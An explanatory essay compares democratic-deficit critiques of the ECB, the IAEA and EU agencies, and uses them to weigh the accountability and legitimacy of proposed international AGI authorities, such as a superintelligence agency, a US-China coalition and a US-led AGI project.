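# What democratic-deficit critiques of the ECB, the IAEA and EU agencies show about an international AGI authority

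## Supranational expert bodies and the meaning of democratic deficit

A supranational body is an organisation that states create by treaty and whose decisions can bind those states, or people and companies inside them, without each state's consent to each decision. A supranational expert body is one run by specialists rather than politicians. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro, is the clearest example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has some of the same features. So do the agencies of the European Union (EU), whose work includes assessing medicines and certifying aircraft.

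Critics have long said that such bodies suffer from a democratic deficit, a gap between the power a body holds and voters' ability to direct, contest or end its use, either themselves or through those they elect. The charge now matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Several proposals would set up an AGI authority, an international body to license, restrict, inspect or build the most advanced AI. Erman and Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, observe in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that public discussion of such ideas, including an IAEA for AI, tends to focus on whether they would work, and much less on who would set the body's goals.

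### Insulation and accountability

Insulation is the legal protection of a body and its officials from instruction, removal or budget pressure by elected politicians, and some bodies have more of it than others. The European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) bars members of the ECB's decision-making bodies from seeking or taking instructions from governments or EU institutions, and governments undertake not to try to influence them. The IAEA's Statute has a similar ban on outside instructions, but it also places the agency's head, the Director General, "under the authority of and subject to the control of" a Board of Governors on which member states sit. A majority of governments on the Board can therefore direct the Director General, although no single government has the right to direct the agency's staff.

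An insulated body may still be accountable, depending on how accountability is defined. The legal scholar and political scientist Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it narrowly enough that one can check whether a body is accountable. In his definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

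This definition excludes several practices that often pass for accountability. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine them. Consulting the public before a decision does not count either, because accountability means answering for conduct afterwards. An official who reports to a committee that can do nothing in response is only supplying information. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, however, and he includes informal ones such as damaging publicity.

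That allowance matters for the ECB, whose President must report to the European Parliament. Members can question the President and condemn a policy in public, but they cannot dismiss anyone or reverse a decision. *Two sides of the same coin* (Mittermaier, 2017), a study for the campaign group Transparency International EU, described the arrangement as answerability rather than democratic control. A harsh hearing counts as a consequence on the wide reading of the term, though it is much weaker than the power to remove someone.

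Bovens distinguished democratic, constitutional and learning perspectives on what accountability is for, and pointed out that each may reveal different deficits. A body whose every act can be challenged in court could do well from the constitutional perspective and still leave voters with no way to change its policy.

### Two chains of delegation

Political scientists often describe parliamentary government as a chain of delegation. At each link, one party hands power to another and then tries to hold it to account for how it uses that power. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm 2000) set out the theory, and a 2003 book of the same title by Strøm and colleagues compared 17 West European countries on four links. Voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants.

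Voters who dislike what a national nuclear regulator is doing can elect a parliament with a different majority, which installs a different government. The new minister can issue new instructions or look for a new head of the agency, and parliament can rewrite the law under which the agency works. If an earlier parliament made the regulator independent, the minister may have no right to instruct it, but parliament can usually take that independence back by an ordinary law. The voters' control is indirect, but every step depends on the same electorate.

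The chain of accountability works imperfectly even in national governments. Strøm judged parliamentary government better suited to picking the right people than to controlling them once they hold office, and counted ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among its disadvantages. An international body should fairly be compared with this imperfect national chain, not with an ideal one.

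In a treaty body the chain runs from voters to parliament, to the government, to a council of states, to a board, and finally to a secretariat. The IAEA's Statute shows what happens along the way:

- **From voters to government.** This part is the same as at home, except that few elections turn on nuclear inspections. A voter's opinion on the subject comes bundled with opinions on taxes and hospitals.
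- **From government to the General Conference.** Every member state sends one delegate, who has one vote. Voters who have replaced their whole government have changed a single vote in the Conference. The other votes belong to governments that answer to other electorates or, in some member states, to no freely voting electorate at all.
- **From the General Conference to the Board of Governors.** The Board has 35 members. The Conference elects 22 of them. The outgoing Board designates the remaining 13 for being the most advanced in nuclear technology, either overall or in their region. A voter's own government may have no seat.
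- **From the Board to the Director General and staff.** The Board appoints the Director General, who is responsible for appointing everyone else. From here on, governments have promised not to interfere.

Information is also lost as it passes back up the same chain. Staff are not allowed to disclose confidential information they learn in their work, so a member of parliament who wants to know what the agency is doing depends heavily on what it publishes and what the government chooses to pass on.

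The drop in influence at the General Conference comes from having many members, and no design could remove it. If one country's election could change the whole agency's policy, voters everywhere else would have much stronger grounds for complaint. The other losses result from choices states made. They could have filled all the Board's seats by election, for example, or given national parliaments a role in choosing the Director General.

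A staffing dispute in late 2026 illustrates how little a government can do about an international agency's decisions. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) reports that Director General Rafael Grossi chose Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, to lead the agency's Department of Nuclear Energy. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023, citing his part in Russian efforts to legitimise the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Grossi sent the nomination to the 35 Board members on 16 November, and by 21 November a Russian diplomat had confirmed the appointment. Three days later, Ukraine's foreign and energy ministries demanded that Grossi reverse it, and the EU expressed regret. Grossi defended the choice, saying he was "not appointing a policy or rewarding a country".

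The Statute supports Grossi on procedure, because the Director General makes appointments and the ban on outside influence applies to Ukraine as much as to Russia. The same rule would protect a Director General who turned down a Russian candidate. Still, Ukraine had about as direct an interest in the matter as any state could have, and it could only protest publicly unless it persuaded a majority of the Board to use its authority over Grossi.

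Officials at the end of the chain may still have some mandate. Erman and Furendal distinguish direct authorisation, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, from indirect authorisation, as when elected governments choose members of the European Commission. An IAEA Director General can claim some indirect authorisation, at least from members with elected governments. Erman and Furendal see a practical difficulty with global institutions, which is that citizens struggle to stay informed about and influence decisions made several levels away from their daily lives.

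### The ECB, the IAEA and the EU agencies

The ECB was established in 1998. Its primary objective is price stability, and since late 2014 it has also supervised banks. Its main decision-making body, the Governing Council, consists of the heads of the euro countries' central banks and a six-member Executive Board. The Council of the EU's *Appointment of the European Central Bank executive board* describes how the board is appointed. Euro-area governments propose candidates, their finance ministers agree on one, and the national leaders make the appointment after hearing the opinions of the European Parliament and the Governing Council. At least 16 of the 21 countries, with at least 65% of the euro area's population, must vote in favour. Any six governments can therefore block a candidate, but the Parliament cannot. Members serve a single eight-year term, which leaves politicians very little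 influence over them after the appointment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a board member, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and only if the Governing Council or the Executive Board asks it to. No government or parliament can overrule an interest-rate decision, though the Court can review whether the ECB has acted lawfully and the member states can amend the treaty.

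The IAEA's Statute of 26 October 1956 gives the agency two tasks, to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to run safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures that verify that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the General Conference. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can cut off the agency's assistance and call for the return of materials, but the Statute gives it no means of forcing a state to comply. In this respect the IAEA is only partly supranational. Safeguards apply to a state's own nuclear activities because the state has requested or agreed to them. Once they apply, however,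 a majority of the Board can find the state in breach without its consent. The Board can also overrule the Director General, and no outside body can overrule the Board's judgement merely because it disagrees.

EU agencies rest on ordinary EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) adopt on a proposal from the European Commission. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Future of EU agencies* (2020), the first two appeared in 1975, and by 2020 there were 37 "decentralised" agencies with tasks as different as food safety and border control. ERA Portal Austria's *European Court of Auditors gives good marks to EU Agencies* (2025) puts the number at 43, including the executive agencies that carry out programmes for the Commission. The member states and the Commission have seats on each decentralised agency's management board, which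 leads the agency and usually appoints its director. Parliament and the Council can change an agency's powers or abolish it by passing another law, but they hardly ever abolish one. The European Court of Auditors found a single closure, that of the European Agency for Reconstruction in 2008, and end dates in only seven of the 37 founding laws. The Commission twice proposed mergers and the elected Parliament refused, so a lack of democratic power does not explain why closures are so rare.

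### Separate complaints under one name

People who speak of a democratic deficit may have any of at least five complaints in mind, and the three cases differ on each.

1. **No one can remove the officials.** This fits the ECB's Executive Board well. It fits the IAEA's Director General less well, given a four-year term and a supervising Board.
2. **No one can change the mandate.** The ECB's objective is part of the EU treaties. IAEA members can amend their Statute if two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference approve and two-thirds of all members then ratify. For an EU agency an ordinary law is enough.
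3. **States have unequal votes.** Thirteen seats on the IAEA's Board go to technologically advanced states. At the ECB, the 21 central bank governors take turns using 15 votes. The five from the largest economies and financial sectors share four of these and the other 16 share eleven, so a governor in the top group can vote 80% of the time and the rest about 69%. Measured per inhabitant, however, the small countries have far more weight than the large ones. Equality between states and equality between people pull in opposite directions here, and a critic has to say which of them is missing.
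4. **Decisions are secret.** The proceedings of the ECB's Governing Council are confidential, and the Council may decide whether to publish the outcome. IAEA staff have to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information.
5. **No court is open to those affected.** The Court of Justice can review what the ECB does. The IAEA's Statute sends disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice, which hears cases between states, so a company or a citizen cannot bring one there.

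An institution can do badly on one of these and well on another. The ECB's leaders are very hard to remove, but a court can review their acts. The IAEA's head works under political supervision, but private parties have almost no way to sue the organisation. The remedies also differ, since publishing minutes would do nothing for a state without a seat, and a new right to sue would not help voters who think the mandate itself is wrong. Each complaint therefore needs examining separately, along with many scholars' reply that some of these features are good reasons to delegate rather than deficits. For an AGI authority, the question is which of these failures would recur, and whether they would come from how its founders wrote the treaty or from the job they gave it.

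## Whether delegation to such bodies is undemocratic

Some political scientists think that no treaty could make an international body democratic. Robert Dahl, in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), concluded that "an international organization is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Others reply that democracies already give unelected experts considerable power at home, and that doing so by treaty is not obviously worse.

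Whether delegation is undemocratic depends largely on what the experts decide. Suppose a treaty body forbids anyone to train an AI system with more than a set amount of computation, and its expert board can raise or lower this limit without asking the member states again.

### Scale, distance and the missing public

Dahl's doubts begin with size. Citizens can have real influence over a small community, but a small community cannot deal with problems that cross its borders. A larger one can, but each citizen has less influence over it. *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (Follesdal and Hix, 2006) traces this trade-off to Dahl's earlier work with Edward Tufte. A limit on AI training is an extreme case. Developers could move to any capable country that stayed outside the treaty, so the body would have to cover most of the world, and each voter, as one among several billion, would have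 almost no influence over it.

Dahl also objected that international bodies are bureaucratic, stand apart from national democratic institutions and give ordinary citizens little role. A population as varied as the world's may have no identifiable common good. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, agree that there is no global public. No legal institution defines who may take part in global decisions, and few people see themselves as members of a world community. They cite the World Values Survey, which covered 70 countries in the 1990s. Only 15% of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world, compared with 38% with their country and 47% with their locality or region.

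It is also unclear who would be entitled to a vote. Erman and Furendal start from the idea that an arrangement is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have an equal say, direct or indirect. They conclude that the people affected by AI should decide the goals of its governance together. But Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a part in OPEC's deliberations. Giving the votes to states instead brings back the conflict between treating states equally and treating people equally. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999), an economist's reply in the same book as Dahl's chapter, also raises this conflict.

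If democracy means roughly equal popular control, Dahl's conclusion is hard to dispute. But the world would not necessarily be more democratic without an international body. People in Kenya have no vote on how large a system an American company trains, and they would not gain one if governments gave up on setting a limit. Erman and Furendal add that AI companies cannot act on behalf of the public, because no one has authorised them to. The fair comparison is therefore between an international body and whoever would decide in its absence.

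### Majone on efficiency and redistribution

Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, argued that some decisions should be kept away from elected majorities. Follesdal and Hix set out his argument before criticising it. Majone saw the EU as a "regulatory state" that mainly corrects market failures. Good regulation is Pareto-efficient, which means it makes some people better off and nobody worse off, whereas redistributive policy creates losers as well as winners. He thought governments could properly delegate efficient regulation to independent bodies, but not redistribution.

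Majone reasoned that a majority in charge of regulation would bend it towards what it wanted in the short term, which would harm the minority and, in the long run, the majority too. He concluded that the EU had a problem of credibility rather than of democracy. He proposed procedural remedies: more open decisions, review by courts and ombudsmen, better expertise, protection for minority interests, and closer scrutiny by parliaments and the press.

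Follesdal and Hix accept the principle but doubt that many policies meet the test. They place policies on a continuum from efficient to redistributive. Technical standards for product safety and court rulings on property are at the efficient end. Interest rates and competition policy come next. There are good reasons for independent experts to run these, chiefly that politicians are tempted to break their own long-term promises, but some people can still lose. Most EU market regulation is further towards redistribution, because opening a market hurts producers who were protected from competition. Spending programmes are at the redistributive end.

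There is a serious case that a limit on AI training belongs near the efficient end. If a sufficiently capable system escaped human control and killed people everywhere, its developers would die too. Each developer may still press on for fear that the others will. A limit that binds all of them could leave each better off, which none could achieve by stopping alone. A government might also break its promise to support the limit once its own companies were close to a breakthrough.

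However, some people lose from the limit. A company that has built data centres for a larger training run loses much of its investment, and a country whose developers are behind may stay behind. Delay also harms some people more than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit reduces the chance of a fatal catastrophe by one percentage point. A healthy person with 60 years to live gains 0.6 years of expected life, while a patient with two years to live gains only 0.02. If a more capable AI would have had a 10% chance of finding a cure worth 20 more years, the patient loses two expected years because of the limit. The patient may support it anyway, for the sake of children or strangers, but the limit is not a Pareto improvement. People who agree about all of this may still disagree about the size of the risk.

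Compensation could in principle leave the losers better off overall, for instance by giving countries without advanced developers access to existing systems. But deciding who pays for it, and how much, would be redistribution.

The answer therefore depends on which part of the decision the board takes. Follesdal and Hix would shield a food safety agency from political interference once lawmakers have set the standards it applies. By analogy, governments could decide how much risk is acceptable and what benefits they will give up to avoid it, and experts could estimate how much computation corresponds to that risk. An expert board that also chose the acceptable risk would be trading some people's interests against others'. EU case law similarly allows agencies clearly defined powers but not wide policy discretion, under the Meroni doctrine. This division would be hard to maintain if experts'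 estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a hundred, because the choice of estimate would then settle the policy.

Europe's experience with technical AI standards gives some reason for caution. The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail on compliance to two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. According to *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, more than half the members of the joint committee responsible represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. The paper does not object to delegation as such, and mentions central banking as a precedent. Its conditions are that the experts are free of vested interests, that they reason soundly and draw on a wide enough range of expertise, and that they keep to a proper role. A board setting a training limit would struggle to meet the first condition, because the companies it regulates produce much of the evidence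 it needs. Erman and Furendal call this the companies' epistemic authority, meaning their standing as judges of what counts as knowledge about AI.

### Moravcsik's comparison with national governments

Majone's defence covers only policies without losers. *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002), by the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, offers a defence that could cover more. It argues that critics hold the EU to a standard that no modern government meets. National democracies also insulate central banks, constitutional courts, prosecutors and technical agencies from elections. EU officials have the most freedom in these fields, while taxation, welfare and schools stay with national governments. In Moravcsik's view, the EU looks undemocratic mainly because it specialises in tasks that democracies usually delegate.

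He gave three justifications for insulation. Most citizens have neither the time nor the wish to master technical questions. Individuals and minorities need protection from majorities. And small groups with a lot at stake often capture elected politicians, so an insulated body may represent the wider public better. His example is trade policy, where a protected industry lobbies hard for its tariff while millions of consumers each lose too little to organise.

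The last of these fits AI well, because a training limit could cost a few developers enormous sums, while the people an accident would harm are scattered across the world. But Follesdal and Hix note that regulators are prone to capture too, since the firms they regulate lobby them more than anyone else does. Extra checks don't necessarily help either. Each additional veto gives a determined interest group another place to block a decision, as Follesdal and Hix say the gun lobby has done in the United States.

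Moravcsik's defence also relies on how little the EU can do by itself. When he wrote, its budget could not exceed about 1.3% of GDP, and it had no police or army. Its staff was about one-fortieth the size of the comparable US federal civilian workforce. Ordinary directives needed between 74% and 100% of the weighted votes in the Council of Ministers, and national administrations had to carry out most of them. A body that could change a training limit by a vote of its own board would lack the most important of these restraints, though it might be just as short of money and police. A mandate that looks narrow can also prove broader in practice, as when the ECB put pressure on elected governments during the euro crisis.

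The comparison with national practice is also weaker for AI because countries have no long record of limiting AI training. Moravcsik could point to decades in which countries had run independent central banks and courts and had, on the whole, chosen to keep them. In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* he extended his defence to global institutions, arguing that those which do about as well as national systems deserve the benefit of the doubt. That standard cannot yet be applied to a new kind of decision, because there is no national system to compare it with.

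He also expected that giving citizens more chances to participate would achieve little, because EU business does not interest them. The five issues that mattered most to West European voters were health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation, and none was primarily an EU responsibility. A limit on AI training could directly affect health care and jobs, so it would be much less safe to assume that citizens had little interest in it.

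### Follesdal and Hix on contestation

Follesdal and Hix concede to Moravcsik that EU policies may be fairly close to what the average European voter wants. They still call the EU undemocratic, because voters never get to choose between rival candidates for its leadership or rival policy programmes.

Part of their argument is that even if experts make good decisions today, citizens need some assurance that they and their successors will continue to do so. A benevolent ruler who answers to nobody offers no such assurance. Competitive elections at least give politicians a reason to respond when opinion changes, and let voters remove those who do not.

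The other part is that people often have no settled view on a complicated policy until parties argue about it in public. Without that argument, a finding that policy matches what voters want means little, since many voters have never heard the alternatives. This also weakens Moravcsik's point about apathy, because an issue may seem dull when no party has had a reason to explain what is at stake.

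They add that a political system without a recognised opposition creates opponents of the system itself. Voters who dislike a national government's policy can support the opposition without wishing to abolish the state. EU voters have no government-in-waiting to support, so discontent with a policy easily becomes hostility to the EU as a whole. This could be the most serious problem for an AGI authority. As at the IAEA, citizens who elected a government opposed to the training limit would change only one vote. Leaving the treaty might be the only promise that government could keep, and if a country with leading developers left, the limit would probably collapse.

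Defenders of insulation can argue that elections correct mistakes only after people have suffered from them. That works for a bad farm policy, but no election could correct an AGI authority's mistake if it set a limit too high and this led to human extinction. A limit set too low can also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths of people waiting for a treatment, but the survivors can still raise it. This is a better reason for insulation than most EU regulators could give. However, it assumes that insulated experts are less likely than politicians to set the limit too high, and Follesdal and Hix insist that someone has to show this rather than presume it.

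Their proposals are fairly modest: independent agencies would keep the functions that are purely about efficiency, and the political ones would be opened to competition. Candidates for President of the European Commission would declare themselves before the European elections and publish manifestos. The Council would reveal who proposed what, which amendments failed and who was on the losing side. Candidates to lead an AGI authority could similarly publish their positions on acceptable risk before governments chose between them, and dissenting board members could publish their reasons. In *Regulating AI without the people*, an opinion piece on the EU's AI Act, Alrawi (2025) goes further and would require public forums, such as citizens' assemblies, before countries adopt their AI plans. These forums would let people hear the alternatives, but would not by themselves let anyone remove a decision-maker.

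### Input, output and the quality of procedure

Scholars usually frame this dispute in terms taken from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), he distinguished input legitimacy, which a decision has if it reflects what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which it has if it effectively serves their common welfare. Majone's independent regulators rely mostly on output legitimacy.

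Scharpf did not think the EU's output was good enough to settle the matter. As Moravcsik summarises the critique, EU rules make it easy to remove barriers to trade and hard to agree on common social protection, even though most Europeans want to keep their welfare states. Moravcsik answers that welfare spending, for which figures were public, had held up, and that Scharpf's own research found little evidence of a race to the bottom.

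The ECB can point to the inflation rate, and the public can see when it misses its target. An AGI authority enforcing a training limit would have no such figure, because no catastrophe would happen whether the limit worked or the danger was never real. The limit's drawbacks would be visible either way, so the authority would find it hard to earn acceptance by results and would need to rely more on how it makes decisions.

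Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, called that third source of acceptance "throughput legitimacy" in a 2013 article in *Political Studies*. It is the quality of the process between input and output, which she judges by whether the process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. In her view, good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but a good procedure cannot make up for the lack of either. A corrupt or secretive procedure, however, can discredit a policy that is popular and works. An AGI authority with careful hearings and published reasoning would avoid this damage, but it would still need some other claim to obedience.

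### Standards for bodies beyond the EU

Unlike most international organisations, the EU has an elected parliament and a court that can review its acts. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, proposed a standard for bodies that lack these. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which gives people a reason to follow a body's rules even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. If an AGI authority were legitimate, a developer who considered its training limit too low would still have a moral reason to respect it.

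Buchanan and Keohane do not require global democracy, because the conditions for it do not exist. They also do not think the consent of states is enough, because many states do not represent their own people. Even a democracy's consent may not be fully voluntary if staying out would be ruinous, a concern they raise about weak states joining the World Trade Organization. The same concern would apply if joining an AGI authority were the only way to obtain advanced chips. They still want democratic states that respect rights to keep giving their consent, and suggest that members might periodically reaffirm the treaty.

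They add three tests of substance. *Minimal moral acceptability* means the body does not persistently violate the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. A limit on computation would normally pass, but violent enforcement might not. *Comparative benefit* means the body provides something people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better. An AGI authority would have to do better than, for example, identical national laws in the few countries able to train the largest systems. *Institutional integrity* means the body acts in line with its declared procedures and goals. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did badly on this test in the 1990s, when it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A training limit with quiet exemptions for the strongest member's laboratories would fail in the same way.

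Buchanan and Keohane treat these as considerations that add up rather than as strict requirements. A body that protects people from something terrible may still be owed obedience despite some failure of integrity, if the alternatives are worse and it is able and willing to reform. This leniency would help an AGI authority if the danger is as great as its supporters believe, but people who doubt the danger would see no reason to grant it.

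Outsiders must also be able to tell whether a body meets the tests. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require it to justify its important decisions publicly and to release information that independent groups can check and interpret. Critics must be able to challenge the terms of accountability themselves, including who may judge the body and by what standards. If the body persistently withholds the information critics need, they may presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer distrusts a seller who will not let a mechanic inspect a used car. An authority that set a training limit would have to publish the risk estimate, the reasoning behind it and the assumed losses from delay, as far as security allowed.

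Grant and Keohane ask who can punish the same bodies for misconduct. They distinguish accountability to those who gave a body its power from accountability to those it affects. The two can conflict, as when the World Bank has to satisfy both the US Treasury and the poor people its projects are meant to help. Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms in world politics, which would apply to a body limiting AI training roughly as follows.

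| Mechanism | Who can impose a cost | Possible use against the body |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | The director dismisses an official who favoured one developer |
| Supervisory | Member states | Governments remove the director or narrow the body's powers |
| Fiscal | Funders | A large contributor withholds its payments |
| Legal | Courts | A developer challenges the refusal of a permit, if the treaty gives a court jurisdiction |
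| Market | Investors and consumers | Very little, unless the body sells services or borrows |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | National AI safety institutes reject its risk estimates and stop cooperating |
| Public reputational | Other organisations and the wider public | Journalists expose an error or a secret exemption |

Grant and Keohane conclude from this kind of analysis that multilateral organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or undemocratic states. The evidence is mixed, because they also cite 2003 ratings by the One World Trust, a research organisation, which compared the accountability of five multilateral bodies, six companies and seven campaign groups and found no significant difference between the types. They acknowledge too that powerful states have the strongest means of holding multilateral organisations to account. A government that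 hosted the largest AI developers and paid much of an AGI authority's budget could hold it firmly to account, to the detriment of everyone else.

Grant and Keohane distinguish all seven accountability mechanisms, which punish or deter misconduct, from checks and balances, which stop a decision from taking effect until several institutions agree. The distinction matters for a training limit because punishing a board for an irreversible mistake would help no one. A treaty could let the board lower the limit alone but require a second body's agreement to raise it. This rule would favour restriction in every dispute, and those harmed by restriction could fairly ask who had agreed to that.

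## Proposed international AGI authorities and the powers they would hold

Several groups have published designs for an authority that could limit AI training. In most, the authority would police systems that other people build, but in one it would build AGI itself and stop almost everyone else from trying.

### The International Superintelligence Agency

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. ASI, which goes beyond AGI, is AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. A draft treaty that accompanies the book would restrict AI training and some AI research, and create the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to check that countries comply.

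Every country that joined would have one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which would meet at least once a year, set overall policy and adopt the budget. The Conference would also elect ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council, for two-year terms. The permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) would hold the other five seats. They would have no veto on the Executive Council, where most decisions would need only a simple majority.

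The Council would approve challenge inspections of sites where one country suspects another of cheating. It would also appoint a Director-General to run the agency's Technical Secretariat for four years, renewable once. The Council could recall the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, and the draft lists no grounds it would have to prove. This would make the head of ISIA much easier to remove than a member of the ECB's Executive Board, whom only a court can dismiss.

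The Director-General could also act alone if waiting would pose a security risk, immediately changing the amount of computation allowed in training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. If Council members did not reach consensus within 24 hours, they would decide by majority vote. The drafters probably meant this power for tightening limits, but the wording does not rule out loosening them. A scientist whose subject fell inside a new boundary would have to stop work at once, before any government had voted.

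### A coalition led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reuse much of this structure but put two governments in charge. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. Their Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work. Other countries could join the agreement, and the Council could invite them to its discussions or admit them as members, but there would be no conference where all the countries voted.

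The Council could initiate action only by consensus, and any member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Scher and colleagues write that the Council emulates the "NPT's Board of Governors", presumably meaning the IAEA's. The resemblance is slight, since the IAEA's Board is much larger and can act by majority. Scher and colleagues defend the small membership on the grounds that no agreement could work without both countries and that fewer members can change the rules more quickly.

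Under the consensus rule, both governments would have to agree to recall the Director-General, so either could keep in office someone the other wanted to dismiss. The dissatisfied government would have to rely on its veto. The Director-General would have the same thirty-day power as at ISIA, but either government could end a change after thirty days by refusing to approve it.

The agreement would treat training runs according to how many arithmetic operations they use:

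- **Above 10^24 operations**, it would ban the run. Further training of models that already existed would face a lower ceiling of 10^23.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, the country concerned would have to give the Technical Body all the training code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, would both have to approve the run in writing. Developers could use only methods on an approved list.
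- **Below 10^22**, nobody would need permission.

The ban would cover models already in ordinary use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24. People could keep using these models but not modify them heavily. The Technical Body could, subject to a veto, permit larger training runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology.

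Enforcing the limits would also require controlling chips. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. The Technical Body would have to approve any later transfer of AI chips. A cluster of 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need roughly two years to reach 10^24.

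Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took about 8 × 10^25. They would therefore prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence and check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They expect the ban to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people. If a country broke the rules openly, the others could impose sanctions and eventually take other steps to disrupt its project. The restrictions might last for decades.

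Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers, but deny that their plan would make authoritarian rule more likely overall. Without an agreement, they argue, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the superintelligence stayed under human control, perhaps one to ten people would command economic and military power that nobody else could match. A halt would give countries time to create institutions to prevent this. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. They think multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency could reduce the danger of abuse.

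This answer compares the agreement with a world in which somebody has learned to control superintelligence. Elsewhere, the paper argues that developers are not on track to learn this in time. If so, the more likely alternative to the agreement is extinction, which is a stronger reason to sign it but has little to do with authoritarianism. The answer also doesn't address a separate complaint. Even if neither founding government abused its powers, a voter in India would live under limits that India had no vote on, unless the Council admitted India.

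### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed that a US-led group of countries build AGI together. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan, which is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The plan is unusually concrete and includes a draft treaty in plain English, but Forethought published it as work in progress and does not currently plan to take it further.

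The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later by buying a stake. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join.

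Under Forethought's proposal, members would receive equity, and countries would vote in proportion to their share. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also invest, but would not get votes. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on a board of governors. The proposal does not describe a director or a procedure for dismissing one.

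A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting constraints on the values it follows, releasing it and deciding which countries are in good standing. The main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries need real influence over only a few decisions for the project to deliver most of its benefits.

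The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Member countries would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's permission. That ceiling is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. To get permission, a developer would have to accept oversight showing that the model would not become able to automate much of AI research. The project could change the ceiling as algorithms improved. The draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include changing the ceiling, so the United States could apparently do that alone as well.

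Forethought wants this near-monopoly so that the project has room to slow down. It argues that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable, and a developer with close rivals might not dare to take one. Countries outside the project that stayed below the ceiling and did not attack members would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would bar countries that did not meet these conditions from all AI-related trade. Political scientists call this conditionality, meaning that a country gets something it needs only if it adopts certain policies.

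Votes would offer little protection if the United States seized the data centres once they contained AGI. The project would therefore place half of its computing power in other founding countries and give every founding member's leaders access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, it would also encrypt the finished model, divide it among the founders and require two-thirds of them to agree to unlock it.

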